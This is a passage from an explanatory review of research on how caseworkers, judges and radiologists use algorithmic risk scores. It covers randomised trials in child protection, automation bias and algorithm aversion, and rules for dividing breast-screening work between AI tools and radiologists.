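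All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The estimate for injuries is compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. In an earlier version, revised in August 2025, Grimon and Mills estimated the fall at 29%.

The combined index is barely statistically significant. The researchers preregistered the six outcomes but not the index. Most other ways of combining the outcomes gave similar results, and the weakest result had a p-value of 0.10.

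Two further results support a real effect. Extreme harm, defined as the top 1% on the index, was about 60% less common when workers could see the score, a difference of about 20 children. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance either. The tool was also temporarily unavailable for about a tenth of the families assigned to have a score, and their children fared much like those whose scores the trial had hidden.

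Grimon and Mills found no significant effect on new reports to the agency or on removals from home, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. The tool's main developer also helps lead the wider programme that the research belongs to. This does not invalidate a randomised comparison, but it makes independent replication more valuable, because validation studies by developers have tended to report better results.

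### How the score could help without changing the investigation rate

The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they saw the scores, and seeing the scores did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that other caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

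The Colorado teams chose different children to investigate when they could see the score. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when the score was hidden and on about 11% when it was available. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterward, on average, if the team had seen the score, although this difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

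Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes slightly more often when the score was available. Almost all of the reduction in harm was among complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the trial cannot show whether the number itself helped, since a reminder to consider the family's history might have had some of the same benefit.

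A high score is also not always a good reason to investigate. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. The law prevents the agency from investigating when the current allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, whatever the family's history.

### Would forcing workers to follow high scores help?

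Some agencies require an investigation when the score is high enough. Grimon and Mills estimated what such a rule could add, without testing it on families, by looking at high-scoring children whom teams had chosen not to investigate. Among those with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had not seen the score, but about 0.1 when they had. The difference has a p-value of 0.07.

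Requiring an investigation above a certain score might therefore have helped the teams that worked without the score. For teams that already used the score freely, few of the children added by this rule were in unusual danger, and each extra investigation would have taken staff time and intruded on a family. Grimon and Mills conclude that such a rule would probably bring little benefit.

That conclusion assumes workers would keep using the score the same way under the new rule. They might treat every score below the threshold as permission to close the report, or spend less time discussing reports above it. Testing the assumption would require a trial of the rule itself.

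Grimon and Mills also estimated how the tool would have done if it alone had chosen which reports to investigate, at the same overall rate. They assumed that any child whom workers investigated, but whom the tool would not have chosen, would have been no worse off without the investigation. The result depends on how much an investigation reduces harm. For plausible values of that reduction, workers who saw the score did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the assumption favoured the tool, this is evidence against automating the decision, but it does not establish that the workers were better.

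Relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did. Access to the score seemed to reduce the high rate at which teams investigated low-scoring Black children. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of that reduction is very uncertain.

### A second trial, with a different response to the score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received either the usual records alone or the same records with a risk score. When supervisors saw the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to children at that risk level. Little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the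 researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

The two child protection trials both support showing the score, but staff responded to it differently. In Northampton County, intervention increased where the score was highest, while the Colorado teams changed which children they investigated without favouring high scorers. The trials also measured different outcomes. A fall in later reports may mean that fewer children came to harm, but reports may also fall because children in foster care no longer live in the household that people had been reporting. Grimon and Mills consider new reports a noisy measure of child welfare, which is one reason they used hospital records. Hospital records for the Northampton children would help show whether the two trials found the same benefit.

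### Evidence from reforms

Where an agency gives everyone the tool at once, researchers have to compare periods, places or people on either side of a threshold. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for some felony sentencing decisions. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

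Part of the reason was that the Virginia judges often spared young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following the tool strictly would have brought some of the benefits that did not materialise in practice, but it would also have made sentences harsher for the young relative to everyone else. Many of the judges' overrides therefore reflect a disagreement about what a sentence is for, which a more accurate score would not resolve.

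Studies have also compared outcomes before and after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, including Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Grimon and Mills summarise this work as finding smaller racial disparities after the tool was introduced and less clear effects on children's welfare. In such comparisons, researchers can mistake other changes in the same period for effects of the tool, a risk that a randomised trial largely avoids.

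### No trial has compared override rules

The Dane County, Colorado and Northampton trials all compared decisions made with and without a score. In each, the person who saw the score made the final decision. None randomly assigned staff or cases to different override rules, so the trials cannot show whether an agency should let staff override the score freely, require a second person's approval or accept only certain reasons.

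An agency could compare override rules by showing all staff the score and randomising which rule applies. Under one rule, staff could override the score freely. Under another, they would need a supervisor's approval, and under a third, they could override only because of a fact the tool lacked. The simplest design would assign each family to one rule and keep it there, as the Colorado trial did with access to the score. But the same worker could then handle families under different rules, and having to justify overrides for one family may make the worker more cautious with the next, even when free to decide. Assigning whole teams to a rule would reduce that problem, though it would require many teams, because teams differ in skill.

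The larger obstacle is sample size. Suppose outcomes under two override rules differ by 0.025 standard deviations on the harm index, half the difference between the Colorado teams' results with and without the score. A trial as precise per child as the Colorado one would need about 37,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Recruiting them at the Colorado county's rate would take 11 years.

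Several agencies could run the same trial together if they used the same rules and measured the same outcomes. A single agency could much sooner detect changes in how often staff override the tool. The Dane County trial found such a change with fewer than 2,000 cases, but the judge's decisions were no more accurate as a result.

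## Why do people follow wrong scores and reject right ones?

A judge who follows wrong scores about as readily as right ones can agree with a tool more often without becoming more accurate, as happened in Dane County. Automation bias is following a wrong score despite contrary information. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, a reluctance to use a tool that is more accurate than the person. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, describe it as being less tolerant of an algorithm's errors than of another person's.

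### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that clearly demonstrates automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

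The suggestions were invented and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not measure how often a real product would mislead doctors. Other estimates are smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites a pooled analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

People are more likely to accept a wrong answer if correcting it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Similarly, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is hard to verify.

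### Rejecting right advice

Even a perfectly calibrated risk tool will often seem wrong. If it gives 100 defendants a 30% risk of missing court, about 30 will miss it, and a judge who read 30% as "safe" will count each of those cases as a mistake. Someone who stops using a tool after seeing such cases may be rejecting it for errors it did not make.

People can rate a tool's advice poorly and still rely on it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated the same advice lower when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much. The paper also cites evidence that people who overestimated their own performance made too little use of an accurate AI. Overconfidence can therefore lead people to reject good advice even if they have nothing against algorithms.

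### Can people tell how accurate a tool is?

Green and Chen tested this in 2019, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 laypeople on a pretrial task and 732 on a lending task. Each participant estimated the risk for 40 real defendants or borrowers whose outcomes were on record, and earned more for accurate estimates. Accuracy was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if not. Answering 50% every time gives an accuracy of 0.75.

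The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. The table shows the average accuracy in four of them and for the tool alone.

| Condition | Pretrial | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Estimate first, then see the score: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Estimate first, then see the score: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score shown, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
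| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Of the other two conditions, one filled in the tool's estimate as the default answer, and the other explained which facts had raised or lowered the score. Neither differed significantly from showing the score alone.

Without a score, participants in the pretrial task did no better than someone who answered 50% every time. About 32% of the defendants missed court or were arrested, so answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.78, as much as the best group. In the lending task, where 26% of borrowers defaulted, the same answer would have earned about 0.81. Participants may therefore have benefited from the scores more by learning how common the outcome was than by telling risky people from safe ones.

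More confident participants were not more accurate, and participants did not rate the tool higher when it had been more accurate on the cases they saw. In most conditions, participants never learned the outcomes, so they had little chance of judging the tool's accuracy. But those who did learn the outcomes were no better at judging it.

Participants also used the scores differently depending on the defendant's race, which the tool did not use but participants could see. In their earlier experiment, with 554 laypeople, Green and Chen found that the score raised risk estimates 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. In the later experiment, they measured the weight participants gave the score, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means copying it. When the tool's estimate was higher than participants' unaided estimates, the weight was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for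 white defendants.

### How caseworkers explain a surprising score

Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which child protection teams discussed 207 reports. For a random subset of reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. Teams were told to reach an initial decision, then look at the score and take it into account.

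When the score matched their decision, caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. The researchers never saw them question such a score. Caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but found middling ones frustrating. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the removal rate for each score, but the teams discussed only the score.

Ignoring a middling score can be reasonable. Removal rates changed only moderately across the middle of the scale, so children with scores of 8 and 12 may warrant the same decision. But a team that had agreed on a threshold would need to know whether each child scored above or below it.

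When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually explained it away. They said the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, and that it did not account for context, such as whether a social worker was already involved. They were partly right, since the tool did not use the new allegation. But they also expected high scores when parents had criminal records, which the tool did not use either.

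The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times in favour of looking into the allegation. Overall, they found no significant association between scores and decisions, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

### Protection from blame

A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public criticism, but a recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from that criticism. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the same risk calculation but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.

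In Albright's model, a judge compares the personal loss from detaining someone with the blame for a release that goes wrong. Suppose the judge's expected loss from setting money bail is 1 and the blame for a bad release is 5. The judge then sets money bail when the risk is above 1/5, or 20%. If the recommendation reduces the blame from 5 to 4, the threshold rises to 25%. A defendant with a 22% risk now avoids money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

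Recommendations can change judges' decisions even when they add no information about risk. Using about 131,000 cases, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Judges already had the risk level, but decisions to release without money bail still rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group.

Part of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she attributes a rise of 30% to 40% among cases near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, for whom the risk level gave judges little new information.

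These results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than convey risk, but they do not establish that blame is the reason. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges who rejected it had to give a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law or to save effort. Albright says only that the results are consistent with the blame explanation.

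Interviews with judges make that explanation more plausible. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts. Many feared news coverage of a release that went wrong, but nobody held them to account in the same way for a needless detention. One judge said he sometimes cited the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. In court, Esthappan heard judges cite the score when it supported their decision and say "despite the risk score" when it didn't.

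This protection works mostly in one direction. A low score helps a judge defend a release, but a judge who detains someone despite a low score faces no political consequences. If blame were the main influence, judges would mostly override upward. They did in the Utah trial described earlier, but the Dane County judge mostly overrode downward, so blame cannot explain every pattern.

### Goals that the score leaves out

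Some people reject an accurate score because they care about something it does not measure. Esthappan watched a judge detain a man who had a low score but faced a felony battery charge involving a high-capacity gun magazine. The judge said the charge outweighed the score.

The judge's decision could be sound even if the score was right. Suppose she considers an ordinary new offence four times as bad as a needless detention, which puts her threshold for detention at a 20% risk. If a new offence by this man would probably be far more serious, say 19 times as bad as a needless detention, her threshold for him is 5%. She could then consistently detain him at a 10% risk and release others at 15%.

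But a serious charge can also make someone seem more likely to offend than he is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges tended to treat low-risk defendants as high risk when the current charge was serious, and were most likely to release high-risk defendants when it was minor. To tell a bad prediction from a different goal, an agency has to know whether the judge thought an offence was more likely or would do more harm.

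The same judge told Esthappan that she would also dismiss the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. The tools in all four courts already counted age, current charges and past arrests. If she meant that he was unlikely to reoffend, she was weighing the same facts differently, which rarely improves a prediction. She had a better reason if she meant that another minor drug offence would do little harm.

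### Deciding before seeing the score

Asking people to commit to a view before they see the score should make them look at the case properly. In Green and Chen's later experiment, this produced the most accurate final answers in both tasks. It also reduced the racial gap in the weight given to higher scores from 0.38 to 0.07.

Participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the score for that case, already showed most of the improvement over having no score. Green and Chen think the scores from earlier cases had trained them. If so, an agency might get some of the benefit by having new staff practise on old cases with scores.

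The Douglas County teams also decided before looking at the score, and they rarely changed their minds afterward. Deciding first protects staff from wrong scores, but it may also lead them to defend their first decision against right ones. It would have added little time in Douglas County, because the teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and had finished most of their discussion before they looked at the score.

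The order may matter less for doctors. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that five junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI's output, though they sometimes abandoned correct ones. Doctors who saw the output from the start did about as well, and some did better. Only a handful of doctors took part, but the result suggests that requiring doctors to make their own diagnosis first could take extra time for little benefit.

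### Pauses and explanations

A forced pause makes staff wait or review the case before they can confirm a decision. A two-minute pause would lengthen the average Douglas County discussion by about a sixth. The labelling experiment suggests that the effect depends on which decisions require the extra effort. If only overrides require it, staff will probably let more wrong scores through.

Software can also limit the delay to uncertain cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose system puts a yellow flag on applications the model is unsure about. The lender may agree with the model anyway, or may use the review to refuse someone the model would have approved. If such refusals fall more often on a protected group, the flag leaves that group worse off. The paper describes what could happen and does not measure the effect on error rates, so an agency would need to test such a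 flag before relying on it.

Explanations have not reliably helped people judge when to trust a score. In Green and Chen's lending task, participants who saw explanations relied more on the score when it turned out to be more accurate, but in the pretrial task they relied more on it when it turned out to be less accurate. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a language model gave doctors a biased answer, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help, although the estimates are very imprecise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

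A plain list of what the tool does and does not use might help more than explaining each score. It would have corrected the Douglas County caseworkers' belief about criminal records, and it could stop a judge from counting a missed hearing twice.

### Feedback and practice with wrong scores

In both of Green and Chen's tasks, people became less accurate when they were told the outcome after each case. In the pretrial task, participants copied the tool's estimate in 43% of first cases but 26% of later ones. This looks like algorithm aversion, but many participants had also started answering 0% or 100%, apparently because the outcomes they saw were always yes or no. Feedback may still help people who aren't shown a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think feedback explains why laypeople predicted reoffending relatively well in one well-known experiment.

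Feedback on groups of cases might avoid this problem. An agency could tell staff that 28 of the last 100 people scored at 30% missed court, and report the equivalent rate for people whose risk level staff had raised or lowered. Collecting these figures would take months, and they would still leave out people who were detained, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed court.

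Staff could also practise on cases where the tool is known to be wrong. Dratsch and colleagues instead showed their readers ten correct suggestions first, and the readers then accepted many wrong ones. Suitable practice cases include those affected by Allegheny County's software fault, which each have a wrong score and a corrected one.

Training could make staff suspicious of every score. Suppose five scores in 100 are wrong, and training raises the number staff catch from two to four. If they also start rejecting five of the 95 correct scores, they make three more mistakes overall than before. A trial of such training therefore has to include plenty of correct scores. None of the experiments described here measured this trade-off.

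In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. Training might explain the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in many other ways.

### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. They point out that judges often override the tools, and that the scores' influence on sentencing in Virginia shrank over time. Judges in Kentucky also rejected many recommendations. Before the state's new law, 32% of defendants avoided money bail, while the law recommended release without money bail for 90%. Even after a 50% rise, to 48%, judges would have been rejecting about half of the lenient recommendations.

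The kind of task explains part of the contrast with laboratory and medical studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Yet the mammogram readers were also experts doing a familiar task. They may have taken less care than usual because the suggestions were fake, so no patient's treatment could have depended on them.

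Workload could matter too, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes research on time pressure as inconclusive. One judge Esthappan interviewed said he went straight to the score when he had no time to read the whole file. An average across all cases could hide this kind of reliance on the score.

The largest difference may be in what researchers measure. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Staff follow 810 of the right ones and 55 of the wrong ones. They would have made 40 of those 55 mistakes without the tool, so the tool caused the other 15.

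| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 86.5% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 55% |
| Correct judgements that the tool overturned | 15 of 60, or 25% |

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses the first measure, which doesn't separate justified trust from bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* uses the second, which includes mistakes people would have made anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* uses the third, which comes closest to measuring harm caused by the tool but requires knowing what each person thought beforehand.

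The second and third measures also require knowing which recommendations were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can call a decision biased without knowing the correct one. Researchers can establish the correct rating for a mammogram, but a defendant's 30% score is not wrong just because the defendant attends court.

Court studies mostly count overrides or compare decisions made with and without the tool. A high override rate shows that judges do not follow scores blindly, but not that they recognise the wrong ones, because a judge who overrides 30% of recommendations could still be following most of the wrong ones.

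The Allegheny County study is more informative here because the researchers knew which scores were wrong and could see that workers resisted many of them. Any agency that finds errors in its records could run a similar test.

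## Can cases be divided in advance between tool and person?

The checking range calculated earlier uses the score to set how much human attention a case gets. The best evidence on rules like this comes from breast screening, where researchers in Sweden tested one in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a practice called double reading. If either suspects cancer, colleagues usually confer before recalling the woman for more tests. Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to an analysis that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite in the Swedish trial's first report. It also takes a lot of radiologists' time when there are too few radiologists, and more than 99% of the scans show no cancer.

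### The Swedish rule

In the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, a tool called Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale is designed so that about a tenth of scans get each score. The score determines how many readers examine the scan and what they see.

| Score | Readers | What the readers see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
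| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10, among the riskiest 1% or so | Two | The same, plus a flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false positive |

Readers examine each scan without the tool's marks before turning them on. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and scans that the tool failed to score went to two readers as usual.

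At least one radiologist therefore reads every scan, and a high score leads to a second reader, not automatically to a recall. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the flagged group.

Showing radiologists the risk score at the outset risks automation bias, but Lång and colleagues did it deliberately. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high.

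### More cancers found with fewer readings

The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the trial's final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Sensitivity is the number of cancers that screening found, as a share of those cancers and interval cancers combined.

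| | With the tool | Two readers, no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the tool found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%. They estimated a 12% fall, with a margin of error from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The rule therefore met this standard, but the trial does not establish that the rule reduces interval cancers.

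The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with the tool and 93 without it. Screening with the tool found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, since many were small and invasive, but others might never have caused harm. The next round of screening should help separate the two, because cancers caught early in one round cannot turn up in the next.

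The trial tested the whole package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Using fewer readers would probably lower detection slightly, which suggests the scores and marks more than made up for it. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit, and most were experienced.

### Could radiologists skip the low scores altogether?

Lång and colleagues grouped the first 39,996 women screened with the tool by the score their scans received. The table leaves out 306 women whose scans had no score.

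| Score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the scans scored 1 to 7, screening would have missed six cancers and spared 253 women a needless recall. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, reading those scans took about 100 hours for each cancer found.

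A study in Córdoba, Spain, tested a rule of this kind. Its registry entry, Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, says that people read only scans the AI scores above 7. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read about a third of the scans and found 15% more cancers, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. The extra recalls must have come from the scans that people read, so a programme that skips human reading of low-scoring scans still has to monitor how radiologists judge the rest.

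### A German study in which radiologists chose when to use the tool

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, kept two readers for every scan (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Its AI tool tags more than half of scans as normal before anyone reads them. If the tool rates a scan among the most suspicious 1.5% and a radiologist judges it normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

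Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some of them.

The comparison with ordinary reading is harder to interpret because radiologists chose whether to use the tool for each scan and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in the tool's software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious scans.

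| Per 1,000 women | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment accounts for which radiologists read the scan and whether the tool had tagged it as normal, and gives most weight to radiologists who often worked both with and without the tool. It more than doubles the apparent gain in cancers found and changes the recall rate from higher to slightly lower, so the study's conclusions depend heavily on whether the adjustment is right.

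Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment with simulations and with a comparison where no effect should have appeared, and it passed both tests. But 43% of scans had no "normal" tag, and these ranged from slightly unclear to alarming. If radiologists moved the alarming scans to their usual software more often than the unclear ones, the adjustment would not fully correct for the difference. This problem could not arise in MASAI, because a computer assigned the scans. PRAIM also has no figures yet on interval cancers, and some of its researchers work for the company that makes the tool. PRAIM's advantage is breadth, since it covered 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers.

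### Learning from past cases who should decide

MASAI and PRAIM both used fixed thresholds. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, is a practical version of the deferral rules described earlier and learns from past cases when to rely on the tool and when on the clinician. For each past case, it needs the tool's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the image. At each level of the score, it assigns new cases to whichever of the two made fewer mistakes on past ones. It might, for example, leave cases with very low scores to the tool and send those with middling scores to a clinician.

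Dvijotham and colleagues tested their CoDoC system on records from UK breast screening. Compared with double reading, it gave 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that an earlier version of PRAIM's approach, tested on old scans, also did well. Radiologists and the tool together detected 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the tool alone, and raised fewer false alarms than either.

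Tests on old records assume that clinicians would decide the same way under the new rule, but clinicians who receive only the difficult cases may do better or worse than they did with the full mix. The prospective studies described here set their thresholds in advance, so they do not test CoDoC's way of choosing them.

An agency can remove part of this uncertainty by running a tool in the background while people work as usual. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, did this with 10,889 women in Scotland and compared 17 ways of dividing the work. In one, the tool replaced the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's, which would have saved 44% of the work but missed one cancer that double reading found. In another, it replaced the second reader only when neither the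 tool nor the first reader recommended recall, which would have saved 37% of the work and missed none of the cancers that double reading found. Such a trial cannot show how staff would behave once the rule applied, but it harms nobody and lets an agency reject a bad rule early.

### What carries over to courts and social work

The Swedish rule works because the score separates cases very well. The 7% of women who scored 10 had 85% of the cancers that screening found. The tool in the first section's invented court is about as accurate as real pretrial tools. There, the riskiest 20% of defendants include only 42% of those who miss court, and one in ten people in the lowest band also miss court. A court that stopped looking at its low-scoring cases would therefore overlook far more of the people it needs to identify than a screening programme would.

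Screening also has a second reader who can be left out of some cases, whereas a bail hearing usually has one judge. The Colorado county is a closer match to screening because about five child protection workers discuss every report there. One worker could handle the low-scoring reports, and the full team could discuss the rest. But the county's score leaves out the new allegation, so a family with no history could get a low score even when the new report alleges a serious injury. The single worker would need to read every allegation and be able to send any report to the team.

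The person under review may know something that changes the decision. Even in screening, about a quarter of the recalls among women scoring 1 to 9 were due to symptoms the women reported themselves, such as a lump. A defendant can also dispute the record behind the score. A rule that gives low-scoring cases less attention should therefore let the person ask for a full review, and a high score should prompt more scrutiny before any detention.

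The selective labels problem is worse in courts and social work than in screening, but how much worse depends on how the rule handles unchecked cases. If a court releases low-scoring defendants without a full hearing, it will still find out how many miss court. If it detains high-scoring defendants without one, it can't find out how many would have missed court. Closing low-scoring child protection reports is also risky, because abuse can continue without anyone recording it.

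### Errors in the cases nobody checks

A cancer that a single reader misses goes undetected until the woman has symptoms. In a Norwegian evaluation, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of*, only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10 with the software version that MASAI used. If that share held in MASAI, the other 55%, or about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the tool's group, came from scans that had a single reader.

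A second reader would not have caught all 45 cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 31% of them. At that rate, a second reader might have seen about 14 of the 45, among roughly 49,000 scans.

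The usual safeguard is to check a random sample of the cases that the rule does not send to a person. With errors this rare, a second reading of 5% of those scans would find fewer than one missed cancer on average. Screening programmes can instead rely on cancer registries, which eventually show what happened to nearly everyone.

A child protection agency has no such registry, so it needs the sample more, and its errors are common enough for a sample to reveal them. Suppose it closes 3,000 reports a year that were scored at 2% risk, and fully investigates a random 300 of them. If six of the 300 involve a child in danger, the agency can estimate that about 60 of the 3,000 do, within a range of roughly 20 to 130. Finding 15 in the sample would be strong evidence that the scores are too low.

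The check has to be more reliable than everyday screening. The caseworker in the earlier example recognised 80% of children in danger and wrongly raised concerns about 10% of the others. Reviewing the 300 reports, she would raise concerns about roughly 34 if 2% of the children were in danger, and roughly 40 if 5% were. Chance alone could produce that difference, so the agency would learn little about the true rate unless it investigated the reports properly.

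A computer should also pick the sample. If staff choose which closed cases to reopen, they will pick those that already look suspicious, and the results will not apply to the rest.

### Less attention to cases marked low-risk

A "normal" tag may lead people to look less carefully. Readers in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag is partly meant to speed up easy cases, so faster reading is a problem only if readers miss more as a result.

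PRAIM's results on this question are mixed. Among scans that the tool tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one reader used the tool, and 2.3 when neither did. But these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with the tool. Readers who used it also recalled slightly more of the women whose scans were tagged as normal, which would be unexpected if they were approving those scans without careful review.

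The MASAI trial may provide a better answer. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the tool on the comparison group's scans. The team can then compare how radiologists judged low-scoring scans with and without seeing the score.

A random sample of low-risk cases would show how many errors they contain, but not whether the label caused them. To find out, an agency can hide the label in a random share of low-scoring cases. If staff find harm in 2% of the unlabeled cases but only 1% of the labeled ones, the label is making them miss harm. Where harm is as rare as cancer in low-scoring scans, it would be quicker to mix in old cases with known bad outcomes and count how many of those cases staff catch.

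### Rare kinds of case

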